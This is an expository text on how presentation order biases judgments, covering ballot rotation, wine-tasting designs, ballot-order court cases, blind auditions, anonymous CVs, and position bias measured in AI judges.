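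Later in the count, the linear votes are no longer shared evenly. When officials exclude the candidate with the fewest votes, each of that candidate's ballots passes to the next preferred candidate who remains. B heads one of the five orders, and D comes second in it. If B is excluded, D therefore receives all of B's linear votes and holds those from two orders, while A, C and E hold those from one each.

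The imbalance can also affect the contest for a party's last seat. For any two candidates in the table, one is listed above the other in three of the five orders. If only those two remain, and no ballots have stayed with candidates who have already won, the one listed higher more often gets 60% of the linear votes and the other gets 40%.

This was a serious problem in the Australian Capital Territory, which also uses Robson rotation. Its electoral commission sampled 5% of the ballots from the 1998 election and found that 22.6% were linear votes. At that rate, a 60–40 split of the linear votes gives one candidate a lead of about 4.5% of the party's votes. The commission concluded that linear voting had helped two members win their seats. In the Molonglo electorate that year, only 110 votes separated the last three Labor candidates.

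The Territory's *1997 Week 12 Hansard* (1997) already records a proposal by a Dr Kirschbaum to fix this by printing a second version of each order, with the same name on top and the rest reversed. For example, 1-2-3-4-5 would be paired with 1-5-4-3-2. Kirschbaum calculated that this would raise printing costs by less than 4%, since the number of ballots would stay the same.

When two candidates remain and all the ballots are still in the count, the repair divides the linear votes equally between them. Each candidate heads two of the ten orders. The other six orders form three pairs, and the candidate who is higher in one order of a pair is lower in the other. The linear votes therefore split five to five. When three candidates remain, as in Molonglo, the linear votes may not split evenly.

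By its 2001 election the Territory was using many more orders, with 60 for columns of five names and 420 for columns of seven. Five names can fill the first three places in 60 ways (5 × 4 × 3), and the 60 orders use each way once. Seven names can fill them in 210 ways, and the 420 orders use each way twice. To share linear votes equally at every stage, officials would need every possible order, which is 120 versions for five names and 5,040 for seven.

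More versions of the ballot make mistakes more likely and take longer to print and check before postal voting begins. They also make it harder to give each polling place an even mixture, and a bundle of 100 ballots can't contain all 420 orders. The Territory's tables allow for at most seven names in a column, so it splits longer lists across several columns. This brings back some of the luck that rotation was meant to remove. Hawkey expects the first column to have an advantage over the second, and a little-known candidate may benefit from sharing a column with a famous one.

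Tasmania had less reason to accept these drawbacks. In a survey of 2006 lower-house ballots from two divisions, 8.3% were linear votes within a party's column. If those votes split 60–40, the difference would be about 1.7% of the party's votes, enough to matter only in a very close contest. In a 2007 upper-house election with a single column of six names, 1.1% of voters numbered straight down and 0.8% straight up.

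Some of the votes that look linear are probably sincere. Another 5.2% of the 2006 ballots were circular, meaning the voter started at a name further down the column, continued to the bottom, then went back to the top. If a column has five names and rotation puts a voter's favourite on top one time in five, we would expect another 1.3% of voters to do the same from the top, producing ballots that look linear. That leaves about 7% that really were linear. Stronger candidates also received up to three times as many linear votes as weaker ones, which suggests that some of those voters were paying attention to the names.

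Hawkey set out four options, from keeping the existing ballot orders to printing every possible order. Doubling the number of orders seems the best compromise for the lower house, because it deals with the most common kind of close finish without restricting how many candidates a party can nominate. The case for any change is weak in elections with a single column.

### Balancing the neighbours

Robson's orders balance the places each name appears in, but not the names it follows. In the four orders made by moving each name up one place (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC), B follows A three times and comes first once, so it never follows C or D. Tasting panels have the same problem, because the flavour of one wine can change the verdict on the next.

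Suppose A is an outstanding wine that lowers the next wine's score by 2 points. If four judges each taste in a different one of these orders, B loses 2 points from three of them, or 1.5 on average, while C and D lose nothing. B could finish below an equally good wine even though every wine has held every place once.

In 1949 the statistician E. J. Williams published a method that balances both the place each item holds and the item it follows. For four items it gives the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB, in which each item holds every place once and follows every other item once. The wines B, C and D now each lose 0.5 points from following A, so the order no longer affects how they rank against one another.

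The first order begins with the first item and takes the rest alternately from the front and back of the list, which gives A, B, D, C. Each new order moves every letter forward by one, with D becoming A. If we count forward through the four letters and return to A after D, B is one step after A, D is two after B, and C is three after D. Because these gaps all differ, no item directly follows the same item twice. An odd number of items needs twice as many orders as items, so five wines take ten orders, and each wine directly follows every other one twice.

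A Williams design doesn't remove carryover altogether, because no wine can follow itself. In the example, A avoids the 0.5-point loss that the others suffer. More generally, suppose a judge takes off a fraction c of the previous wine's quality. With n wines and n judges using a Williams design, the average score is:

average score = (1 + c/n) × quality − (c/n) × total quality of all the wines

The last term is the same for every wine, so contrast widens the gaps between the wines slightly but doesn't change their ranking. If c is 0.1 and there are four wines, a gap of 10 points becomes 10.25.

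Place effects cancel completely under the same conditions. Separate random orders for each judge would cancel them only approximately, because two judges might start with the same wine.

Tasting panels can give each judge a different order because one bottle fills several glasses. The organisers have to code every glass and pour a different series for each judge, and the judges can't discuss a wine as they taste it because they aren't all tasting the same one. The organisers should also draw lots for who gets which order, because if one judge is far more generous to first wines than the others, whichever wine that judge tastes first will still gain.

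The number of judges is a bigger obstacle. The panels of four that Hodgson studied received 30 wines at a time, and a full Williams design for 30 wines needs 30 judges. With four judges, two could taste the wines in one order and two in reverse. Every wine's average position would then be 15.5, which would cancel a steady rise or fall in marks. It would not cancel a bonus for being tasted first, since only the first and last wines in the order would get it.

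A Williams design also doesn't balance which item came two places earlier. In the model that Radbruch and Schiprowski fitted to German interviews, the candidate before last made up about a fifth of the interviewer's standard of comparison by the fourth interview. The immediate predecessor had far more weight, so balancing it alone should remove most of the problem.

### Contests with one order

Live contests can't rotate the order between judges, because a pianist, for example, plays a concerto once, in front of the whole jury. Organisers can instead draw lots, seed the performers (order them by merit), or arrange the programme themselves.

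The Queen Elisabeth Competition draws lots once for all its rounds, so a pianist with a low number has to play early in every round. In a competition of three rounds, a single draw gives each pianist a one-in-four chance of being in the first quarter of the order every time, compared with about one in 64 if there were a new draw for each round.

Reversing the order between two rounds would do even more to offset a steady rise in marks. With twelve performers, someone who played third would play tenth next time, and everybody's two places would add up to 13. But this balances the result only if both rounds' marks count and nobody drops out in between. In a knockout contest, a pianist eliminated after an early slot never gets the late slot that would make up for it.

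Figure skating did nearly the opposite by having the leaders after the first round skate last in the second, so a lucky draw in the first round could help a skater twice. Having the leaders skate first would offset some of the luck but would spoil the finish for the audience.

Eurovision gave up most of its lottery in 2013, and the producers have since arranged the running order of the final, mainly to keep similar songs apart and make a better show. At first, most finalists still drew lots for which half of the show they would sing in, which kept some of the fairness of a draw. Haan and colleagues estimated from the contest's jury years that moving from the start of the show to the end improves a song's placing by 12% of the field. If that estimate still holds, moving from the middle of the first half to the middle of the second improves it by 6%, or about one and a half places among 26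 songs. The producers' choice of position within a half can change the placing by nearly as much again.

Producers who set the running order can separate similar songs, which might reduce carryover, since people seem to compare similar things with each other. But when producers put a strong song near the end to build suspense, they also give it an advantage, without meaning to favour the country. Without a draw, researchers also have no random order to study.

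When the order can't be changed, training the judges may help. Fasold, Memmert and Unkelbach developed training for sports judges to prevent the calibration effects described earlier, which keep early marks near the middle. One way to teach judges the range would be to show them recordings of very good and very poor routines before the first competitor appears.

Even if this kind of training worked, it would address only one possible cause of the late performers' advantage. It would also have to change how judges form their marks, and the briefing for the German grant evaluators showed that this is harder than telling judges about the problem.

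### Florida and Arizona keep a party order

Governments can rotate the order of names on a ballot far more easily than a jury can rotate the order in which it hears concertos, but some have chosen not to. In every race on the ballot, Florida puts the party that won the last election for governor first. The rule dates from 1951 and was still in force at the November 2026 election, as Soule (2026) explains in *Why are Republicans listed first on Florida's ballots?*.

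Democratic voters and organisations challenged Florida's ballot-order rule in 2018. *Jacobson v. Florida Secretary of State* (Pryor, 2020) summarises the trial. Jon Krosnick testified that first place had given Florida candidates an average advantage of about five points, but Michael Barber, an expert for the other side, rejected the estimate. Five points looks high for major-party candidates in a general election. Florida also has no lottery to separate the effect of order from a party's popularity.

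The trial judge accepted the figure and struck down the rule. To replace it, Florida could rotate the names between counties or precincts, or use an order unconnected with party, such as alphabetical order, date of filing or a lottery. Only rotation shares the advantage among the candidates.

State and county officials argued that a uniform order helped voters find their party and prevented layout errors. A representative of a voting-machine company did not know whether its machines could rotate the two main parties, and said the necessary steps could take up to a year. Other places have managed to rotate the order despite these drawbacks.

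The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, threw out the case in September 2020 without deciding whether the rule was fair. Pryor's opinion held that the plaintiffs had not shown the kind of personal injury needed to sue, and that they had sued the wrong official, because county supervisors arrange the ballots. It also held that how to allocate first place fairly was a political question that no legal standard could settle. The full court refused to reconsider the case the following month, according to WLRN's *Court Refuses To Reconsider Florida Ballot Order Ruling* (2020).

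Arizona has a similar rule, but applies it county by county. It has also used rotation and lotteries for years. KJZZ's *Why Aren't Candidates' Names Just In Alphabetical Order On Arizona Ballots?* explains that the state rotates names in some elections, that some cities hold public draws, and that party results set the order in November. In 1958 the state's Supreme Court held that candidates' names had to rotate on voting machines in primaries, after a candidate named Jackson complained that alphabetical order would never put him first.

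A federal judge dismissed the Democrats' challenge to the November rule in 2020, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court revived it two years later. Rakoff (2022), in *Mecinas v. Hobbs*, reasoned that an unfair rule injures a party that has to compete under it, whether or not the rule has changed who won. On the political question, Rakoff thought it was not very hard to find an order that ignores party, and noted that courts had been deciding ballot-order cases for decades.

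The two courts therefore disagreed about whether judges could hear such a case at all. Pryor was right that there is more than one idea of a fair ballot. The Arizona Democrats, for example, wanted to rotate only the two main parties, so an independent would never have been listed first. But a court can decide that an order is unfair without identifying the best one.

Courts that ruled on the merits also disagreed. The State of Arizona's *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2022) cites another appeals court's decision to uphold a West Virginia ballot that put the winning presidential party first. A third appeals court had allowed Minnesota to list the major parties in reverse order of their results at the last election. Minnesota's rule gives the advantage of first place to whichever major party did worst, so it handicaps the leaders and is not neutral.

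The lawyers also argued that Arizona's rule was automatic, that ballots showed each candidate's party, and that the parties had taken turns at the top. Party labels do make an order effect smaller. But taking turns over the years protects candidates much less than rotation does, because the turns can be very long and a party's earlier turns don't help its later candidates. By the time of the *Jacobson* ruling, Florida's rule had put Democrats first in 20 general elections and Republicans first in 14, including the last ten.

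No court tried the Arizona case on its merits. The Democrats and Katie Hobbs, then the secretary of state, agreed to dismiss it, but the Democrats kept the right to sue again, which the State of Arizona complained about in its *Reply Brief in Support of Certiorari* (2022). The state wanted the Supreme Court to erase the Ninth Circuit's opinion, but the justices declined to hear the case that December, according to Democracy Docket's *Arizona Ballot Order*. The opinion remains binding in the Ninth Circuit, and Pryor's opinion remains binding in the Eleventh.

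Hobbs then changed the order by winning the 2022 race for governor. The Arizona Daily Star's *Wondering why Kamala Harris is listed ahead of Donald Trump* (2024) reports that she won five counties, including Maricopa, which has more voters than all the other counties combined. Democrats were therefore listed first in those five counties in 2024. The newspaper took the party's 2022 victories as evidence that the rule is no handicap. They are weak evidence, because a candidate listed second can lose votes because of that position and still win.

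Arizona's House voted 59 to 0 for a bill that would have ended the rule. The Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2045* (2025) describes a plan to rotate the parties within each precinct from 2027, so that each would hold every place about equally often. LegiPlex's *Arizona House Bill HB2045* (2025) records no step after a committee report in March 2025, and BillTrack50, another tracking service, lists the bill as dead. Fischer's *Party performance decides ballot order in Arizona elections* reported that party results still set the order in September 2026.

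### New Jersey's county line

New Jersey changed its primary ballots, but the change removed more than an advantage of order. In most counties, the ballot had listed all the candidates endorsed by the local party organisation in a single row or column, known as the county line. A little-known candidate for county clerk could share the line with a famous senator. Challengers appeared elsewhere, sometimes alone in a distant column or beside people running for other offices.

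Andy Kim, a congressman running for the US Senate, sued over the design in February 2024. A federal judge suspended it for that June's Democratic primary, and county clerks had to group the candidates by office instead. In 2025 the state passed a law that replaced the line with this layout.

Estimates put the line's value at 10 to 12 percentage points, several times the usual gain from being listed first in a Californian primary. The line's figure should not be read as a position effect alone. Candidates on the line often had a prominent place, but they also appeared in a full slate, which made it easy to vote straight down or across the ballot, and the layout showed voters whom the party had endorsed.

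An endorsement also helps off the ballot, through donors, volunteers and leaflets, and party leaders may prefer to endorse people who were likely to win anyway. Comparing the same endorsed candidate in counties with and without the line would remove much of the endorsement's effect, provided the local organisations were equally strong, but it would not separate the effect of position from that of grouping. Officials would have to keep the line and draw lots for where it appeared on the ballot to separate those two effects.

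Grouping candidates by office separates the members of a team on the ballot, and a lottery or rotation within each office can then address the effect of name order. Neither change stops a party from campaigning for its favourite, so some of the 10 to 12 points may remain under the new ballot. That part would be due to campaigning rather than name order.

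## Do blind procedures remove order effects?

Most blind procedures leave order effects in place. A screen at an audition hides who is playing, but the jury still hears the players one after another. Keeping first-round results from second-round judges and having judges write down their marks before they talk to each other both limit order effects. Neither rule removes an effect that all the judges share because they heard the players in the same order.

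### What the judges don't know

| Hidden from the judges | Example | Possible influence on an order effect |
|---|---|---|
| Who the candidate is | Audition behind a screen | May weaken carryover between similar people |
| Price and label | Blind wine tasting | May weaken contrast with a famous wine served just before |
| Earlier marks | A second jury that hasn't seen the first jury's results | Stops a lucky place in one round from raising marks in the next |
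| Other judges' marks | Judges who mark before they confer | Stops one judge's order effect from spreading to the others |

Hiding names or labels probably does little to reduce order effects. In the German interviews, the previous student had more influence when the two students shared characteristics such as sex. A screen hides a musician's sex, which might weaken that influence, but candidates for the same orchestra job play the same instrument and the same excerpts, so they are still very easy to compare. The *Bake Off* judges don't know whose dish they are tasting, and the first dish still has an advantage. An AI judge that doesn't know which models wrote the answers still has to read one of them first.

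Hiding information might even make order matter more. A ballot without party labels is a kind of blind procedure, because it hides information voters would use. In North Carolina's judicial races, flipping the order of the parties misled voters only when the ballot had no labels. A jury that knows nothing about a player's training or reputation may also rely more on comparison with the previous player, though voters' behavior is weak evidence of how professional musicians judge.

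### Orchestra auditions

Until the 1970s, the music directors of the major American orchestras largely chose the players themselves, often from the students of a few teachers. Most orchestras then opened their auditions to more players and put a screen between the player and the jury. Some laid a carpet to muffle footsteps. Where there was no carpet, the personnel manager might ask a woman to take off her shoes and make the sound of footsteps himself.

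In *Orchestrating Impartiality*, Goldin and Rouse (2000) asked whether the screens helped women. They collected audition records from eight orchestras, covering 7,065 musicians and 588 rounds between the late 1950s and 1995. About 84% of the preliminary rounds used a screen, but only 17% of the finals did.

Across all these rounds, women did worse relative to men when there was a screen. Goldin and Rouse thought the screens had encouraged more women to audition, including weaker players, though they could not confirm this. A later online experiment makes their explanation more plausible. In *Discrimination, Rejection, and Willingness to Apply*, Boring, Coffman and colleagues (2025) found that hiding candidates' sex and age made people who don't fit the stereotype for a technical job more willing to apply.

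Goldin and Rouse compared the same musicians with and without a screen, so that changes in who auditioned wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of the screen. The table gives the percentage who got through each round, among musicians who played that round both with and without a screen. The last column is the estimated benefit of the screen to women relative to men, in percentage points, after adjusting for the year, the musician's experience and other factors. Standard errors are in brackets.

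| Round | Women, screen | Women, no screen | Men, screen | Men, no screen | Adjusted benefit to women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary, no semifinal to follow | 28.6 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 22.5 | 11.1 (6.7) |
| Preliminary, semifinal to follow | 20.0 | 13.3 | 8.3 | 0 | −2.5 (25.1) |
| Semifinal | 38.5 | 56.8 | 36.8 | 29.5 | −23.5 (13.3) |
| Final | 23.5 | 8.7 | 0 | 13.3 | 33.1 (18.1) |

The large benefit in the finals is based on very few people. Women won 4 of 17 attempts with a screen and 2 of 23 without one, while men won none of 12 with a screen and 2 of 15 without one. In the semifinals, the screen seems to have hurt women. Goldin and Rouse suggest that committees may have deliberately advanced women when they could see them, in which case the screen prevented bias for women as well as against them. This is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

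The effect on hiring is just as uncertain. A completely screened audition raised a woman's chance of getting the job by about 1 percentage point more than a man's, with a standard error of 1.3 points. That would be a large gain, since fewer than 3% of candidates win an audition, but it could easily be chance. Goldin and Rouse also estimated from the membership lists of eleven orchestras that screens made a new member 7.5 points more likely to be a woman, though chance could explain that figure too.

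They acknowledged that some estimates failed the usual tests of significance and that one persistent result went in the opposite direction, and they said they were relying on the weight of the evidence. But their conclusion also said that the screen raised women's chances by 50% in certain preliminary rounds and severalfold in the final, and politicians and TED speakers repeated those figures.

### What survives the criticism?

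Pallesen's *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination* points out that the regressions behind the last column contain at least eight tests, only one of which has a p-value below 0.05. A strict correction for eight tests raises that p-value from 0.042 to 0.33. Even without the correction, the harm in the semifinals and the benefit in the finals are about equally large relative to their standard errors, so we can't accept one and dismiss the other as noise.

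Pallesen also reads the raw figures as weak evidence that screens help men. This reading is no better supported, because it doesn't account for a possible change in who auditioned.

The Japan Times' *Blind auditions help women succeed* (2019) reports that the statistician Andrew Gelman could not work out where the 50% came from. Goldin told the newspaper that it came from musicians who had auditioned both blind and non-blind. The likely source is the first row of the table, since 28.6 is 48% more than 19.3. In the finals, 23.5 is 2.7 times 8.7, but this "severalfold" difference is based on four wins against two. Graph Paper Diaries' *From the Archives* (2019) quotes Gelman's view that the researchers had been pretty clear about the limitations.

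Screens may still have an effect even though the estimates are imprecise, and other evidence suggests that hiding identity can reduce favouritism. The Japan Times reports that when reviewers of Hubble Space Telescope proposals stopped seeing who had written them, women succeeded more often than men for the first time in 18 years of records. Fang and O'Flaherty (2020), in *Orchestrating Even More Impartiality*, used surnames to identify Asian musicians in eight orchestras and found that the orchestras hired about four times as many when they used screens. It is reasonable to believe that screens make hiring fairer, but the study had no records of who auditioned and covered too few orchestras to establish the size of the effect.

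Even a perfect screen would not change the order in which candidates play. Someone who follows a brilliant player would still be heard right after that player. The screened preliminary rounds had 40 candidates on average, each playing for 5 to 10 minutes, so a jury would listen for between three and seven hours. Goldin and Rouse compared women with men, not early players with late ones, so their results can't show how much the order mattered.

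### Anonymous CVs

Hiding information can also change how people interpret what remains. In 2009 France's public employment service invited firms with more than 50 employees to try anonymous recruitment, and 62% agreed. *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials, describes the design. For each vacancy, an agent chose a pool of suitable applicants, and a random draw decided whether the firm received ordinary CVs or ones without names, addresses, photographs, ages and family details.

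Anonymous CVs hurt the minority applicants, defined as immigrants, children of immigrants and people from deprived neighbourhoods. Their interview rate was 2.4 percentage points below that of other applicants with ordinary CVs and about 13 points below with anonymous ones. The gap in hiring widened by 3.7 points.

Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015), in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*, attribute this partly to which firms volunteered. Those firms had been more willing than others to interview minority applicants, and anonymity stopped them from favouring such applicants. J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes* describes another likely reason. Minority applicants more often had gaps in their work history, and these firms tended to overlook the gaps when they knew the applicant's background, but the anonymous résumés left out the name and address that revealed it.

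A pilot in Helsinki fits the first explanation. *Anatomy of An Anonymous Hiring Pilot* reports that when the city required anonymous hiring for certain jobs, it hired more applicants with foreign names. Once managers could choose whether to take part, self-selection appeared there too. The French result is therefore a poor guide to what a compulsory rule would do, although the French government relied partly on it when dropping the policy in 2015.

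Neither policy changes the order in which a recruiter reads the CVs. An average applicant can still look good after a poor one, and with fewer details on each CV, the recruiter may rely more on that comparison.

### Wine without labels

Competitions call a tasting blind if the judges can't see the price, label, capsule or closure. Bodington reviews the influences that remain. Scores vary at random, and judges' expectations can still affect them. The scoring form at the California State Fair, for instance, lists each wine's grape variety, vintage, alcohol and sugar. Medal thresholds also affect scores. Under a system that awards medals at 80, 85 and 90 points, a set of 8,400 scores had clusters just below those thresholds.

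Many competitions also have judges rate each wine before tasting the next. Bodington lists several ways the sequence could affect a score, including carryover, a tired palate and breaks for meals. Some judges say they are tempted to reward a dry, acidic wine because it is refreshing after several sweeter, more alcoholic ones. Others may compare every wine with the first, or with a mixture of the most recent few, much like the remembered standard in the German interviews. These last ideas are based on anecdotes, but experiments from the 1950s found an advantage for early wines.

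Agreement between judges can't rule out an order effect, because if two judges taste the wines in the same order, part of their agreement may come from the order. At the 2019 State Fair, the correlation between two judges' ratings of the same wines was mostly between 0.3 and 0.7.

In the most famous blind tasting, held in Paris in 1976, French judges ranked Californian wines above celebrated French ones. They tasted and scored the wines one at a time, but nobody has disclosed the order, as Bodington confirmed with the organiser and a journalist who wrote about the event. We therefore can't check whether the winners had favourable positions. Competitions could easily publish the tasting order, which would let others look for an effect.

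### Keeping earlier results from the judges

In a contest with several rounds, organisers can withhold earlier marks from the judges, which can stop luck from building up from round to round. Telling judges to ignore those marks didn't work in the skating contests that Courty studied.

Suppose a skater gets 2 extra points in the first round for performing late. If the second-round judges know the first-round score and move their own marks a quarter of the way towards it, the skater gains another half point. Judges who didn't know the score would not add that half point, but the skater would keep the original 2 points because the first round counts towards the total.

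If the leaders perform last, judges can tell roughly who they are from the running order, even when the scores are hidden. Hiding the exact scores but keeping the groups could increase the bias, because rough hints distorted the skating rankings most. The organisers would need a new random draw for the second round, and new judges, because the old ones remember whom they liked.

Hiding a judge's own earlier marks within a round is less promising. It would make it harder for the judge to even out the day's scores, which Simonsohn and Gino think interviewers do. But an interviewer would still remember the last candidate, and that could affect the next mark.

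### Marking before conferring

When judges discuss a performance before marking it, one judge's error can spread to the others. Suppose nine judges watch recordings in separate random orders, and only the judge who speaks first saw a certain singer last and gave her 2 extra points as a result. If all nine mark independently, this raises the singer's average by 0.2 points. If the other eight move their marks halfway towards the first speaker's, it raises her average by 1.1 points. The discussion also makes the panel's average noisier, so that it is only as reliable as the average of three judges who mark independently.

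Independent marking therefore preserves the benefit of giving judges separate orders, but it can't provide that benefit when they all share one order. If all nine judges see the singer last, the bonus they all give her for appearing last stays in her average whether or not they confer.

Eurovision shows the same limit. In most of the years when juries decided the result, each jury stayed in its own country and could not confer with the others, but all the juries heard the songs in the same order, and later songs still finished higher on average.

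Discussing the marks afterwards may not reveal the problem either. Judges who have all just heard the same outstanding pianist may all find the next one dull, and each will take the others' agreement as confirmation. They would be more likely to notice if someone showed them the running order and pointed out which marks came straight after an exceptional performance.

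## Do AI judges favour a position when options are shown together?

Many AI judges favour a position, and some are far more affected by it than voters are. In one test, older models from four families chose the answer shown first 78% of the time. When the answers swapped places, two strong models from early 2026 changed fewer than 4% of their verdicts on a standard test, but between 12% and 47% on another. Unlike voters, who mostly favour the top of a ballot, AI judges can favour either end of a list.

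A prompt containing two answers is the closest thing an AI judge has to a ballot, but researchers can ask the same judge to decide again with the order reversed, which is impossible in an election. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) drew attention to AI judges' tendency to favour a position. Many later studies reuse MT-Bench, the paper's set of test conversations.

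### Four open-weight model families

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested judges from four open-weight model families, which anyone can download and run: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. The same four families supplied answers to 194 prompts, giving six pairs of answers per prompt. Each of the four judges compared every pair in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments.

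The answer shown first won 77.8% of single verdicts. When the answers swapped places, the judges named a different winner for 55.4% of pairs. The reversal rate was 78.8% for Gemma, 53.4% for Yi, 47.3% for Llama and 42.1% for Qwen.

Many of these pairs were hard to choose between. Two human readers agreed on only 266 of a sample of 400 pairs. But the judges were not simply guessing, because guessing can't produce a reversal rate above 50%.

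To see why, suppose a judge picks answer X with probability p in either order, and its two verdicts are independent. The verdict reverses if the judge picks X and then the other answer, or the other answer and then X:

reversal rate = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

A judge that picks X 90% of the time reverses on 18% of pairs. The reversal rate is highest when p is one half, where it reaches one half. Even if p differs from pair to pair, the average rate can't exceed one half, because the rate for each pair is at most one half.

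Gemma's 78.8% therefore can't be independent noise. Yi's 53.4% is much weaker evidence, because with 1,164 pairs it is just over two standard errors above 50%.

If a judge ignores the content, it might pick the first place with probability q each time it sees a pair. When the pair is shown again in the opposite order, the judge names a different winner if it picks the same place both times, which happens with probability q² + (1 − q)². Gemma's reversal rate fits a q of about 0.88. A judge that followed position on some pairs and content on others could have the same rate, so this is only one possible description of Gemma.

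Llama and Qwen reversed on fewer than half of their pairs, and Awuni and colleagues note that these rates alone can't separate noise from a mild position effect. The win rates for each position show that the judges favoured the first answer. On average, an answer won about 77.8% of the time when it came first and 22.2% when it came second, a gain of 55.6 percentage points. Only reversed pairs can contribute to this gain, because in the others the same answer wins from both places. Since 55.4% of pairs reversed, the first place must have won both times in nearly all of them, compared with about half if the reversals were pure noise. Each judge saw the same number of pairs, so Llama and Qwen must have favoured the first answer too.

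### Reversal rates and vote shares are different measures

The reversal rate counts every verdict that changes with the order. The gain from first place is a net figure. Reversals that favour the second place cancel those that favour the first, so the gain can't be larger than the reversal rate and can be much smaller.

In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a model called JEV compared pairs of statements in two political science studies. When the order of the statements was swapped, it reversed its choice on 8.8% of pairs in the first study and 8.5% in the second. Despite these similar rates, it leaned towards the second statement by 3.6 percentage points in the first study and had almost no lean in the other. Few of the reversals were random variation, since JEV picked the same winner 98.6% of the time when it received an identical request again.

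Election results usually show only the net effect of ballot order, because nobody votes twice in the same race. An AI judge with a small net lean towards one position may still change its verdict often when the options swap places, sometimes favouring the first position and sometimes the second. Similarly, the mistakes of misled Democrats and Republicans roughly cancelled out in North Carolina's evenly matched precincts.

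Confusing the two measures can also make published results hard to interpret. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and reported how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The figures range from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 points for Qwen 3 8B. Without ties, a difference of 19.2 points would mean that being shown first raised or lowered an answer's win rate by 38.4 points, so the reversal rate would be at least 38.4%. But the paper reports a reversal rate of 18.9% for Qwen 3 8B on the same benchmark. Ties may explain the mismatch, because when a judge declares many ties, the first answer wins less than half the time even if order has no effect. The reversal rates are easier to interpret than the differences from 50%.

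The same study shows that asking again in the same order is a poor check for order effects. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1, yet it was among the most affected by order.

### Close calls

Order matters more when a judge finds the choice hard. Norman and colleagues measured reversal rates for 17 judges on MT-Bench, where people had chosen the answer they preferred, and on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. The table gives percentages for six of them, and the last column shows how often each judge picked the correct answer, excluding ties.

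| Judge | Reversals, MT-Bench | Reversals, JudgeBench | Correct, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5 | 2.0 | 96.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 95.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4 | 10.5 | 81.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7 | 25.3 | 66.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7 | 38.0 | 67.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9 | 36.7 | 64.5 |

The average reversal rate rose from 9.9% to 17.3% on JudgeBench, which is the harder test for most models. But Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always identified the right answer there and reversed less often. Similarly, being listed first on a ballot matters least in races where most voters already have a favourite.

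Suppose a judge always gives the first answer 2 extra points. Swapping the order reverses its verdict only if the two answers are less than 2 points apart in quality. If the gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 20 points, the verdict reverses on 10% of pairs. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 4 points, it reverses on 50%, although the judge's bias is the same. We therefore can't tell which of two judges is more biased by comparing their reversal rates on different sets of answers.

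In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied how close the answers were in quality. They used 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy version, the answers came from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, all six came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. All 13 judges were less consistent on the hard version. The share of pairs with inconsistent verdicts rose from 7.2% to 25.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 14.3% to 43.6% for GPT-5 Chat and from 22.1% to 57.3% for Llama 3.1 8B.

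They had also run a smaller check on 1,120 pairs, where the inconsistency rate was 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3 4B and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. These rates count a change from a win to a tie as inconsistent, so the limit of one half doesn't apply. A judge that picks one of three verdicts at random agrees with itself a third of the time, and independent noise can make at most two thirds of pairs inconsistent, a limit that Llama 3 8B exceeded.

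People were inconsistent as well. When 20 graduate students compared answers to 50 of the questions, their verdicts conflicted between the two orders on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones. Different students judged each order, so these figures include ordinary disagreement between people and don't show that people are more affected by order than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The low reversal rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on MT-Bench don't carry over to every task. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested both models, along with six others, on chatbot answers that contain advertising. Between 12% and 47% of their verdicts changed after a swap, depending on the condition and the quality being judged. These figures also count changes to and from a tie. GPT-5.4, which had reversed about three times as often as the other two on MT-Bench, was the only one of the eight judges with no clear overall preference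 for either position. An organisation planning to use an AI judge should therefore measure its reversal rate on the kind of material it will judge.

A panel of AI judges should also be tested with the settings it will use in practice. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the models' reasoning before each verdict, and Feng and colleagues found that one model, gpt-oss-120b, became more consistent when it reasoned for longer.

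### First or last?

AI judges differ in which position they favour. The models that Awuni and colleagues tested favoured the first answer, but *Can AI Judge You?*, a November 2026 study of hiring by Roy, Majumdar and Deb, found the opposite. Roy and colleagues wrote résumés for 14 jobs with the help of GPT-5.6. They then made stronger versions by adding qualifications that an employer would like, and weaker versions by removing ones that the job required. Human experts agreed with the intended ranking in about 80% of their judgments.

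MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B compared the résumés in pairs, and all four chose the stronger résumé more often when it came second. Nemotron chose it 58% more often, the largest difference, and DeepSeek chose it 45% more often. When the stronger résumé came first, these two models chose it less than half the time. Roy and colleagues conclude that the weaker candidate was then more likely to win. The judges could also declare a tie, so this conclusion depends on ties being fairly rare.

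The models also picked one candidate from lists of four, each shown in all 24 possible orders. The lower the strongest candidate was listed, the more likely it was to win, whereas the top place is usually the best one on a Californian ballot.

If a firm compares each new applicant with the current favourite and always lists the favourite first, these judges would tend to help applicants considered later. The wine tasters in Ontario seem to have done the reverse, usually keeping their current favourite.

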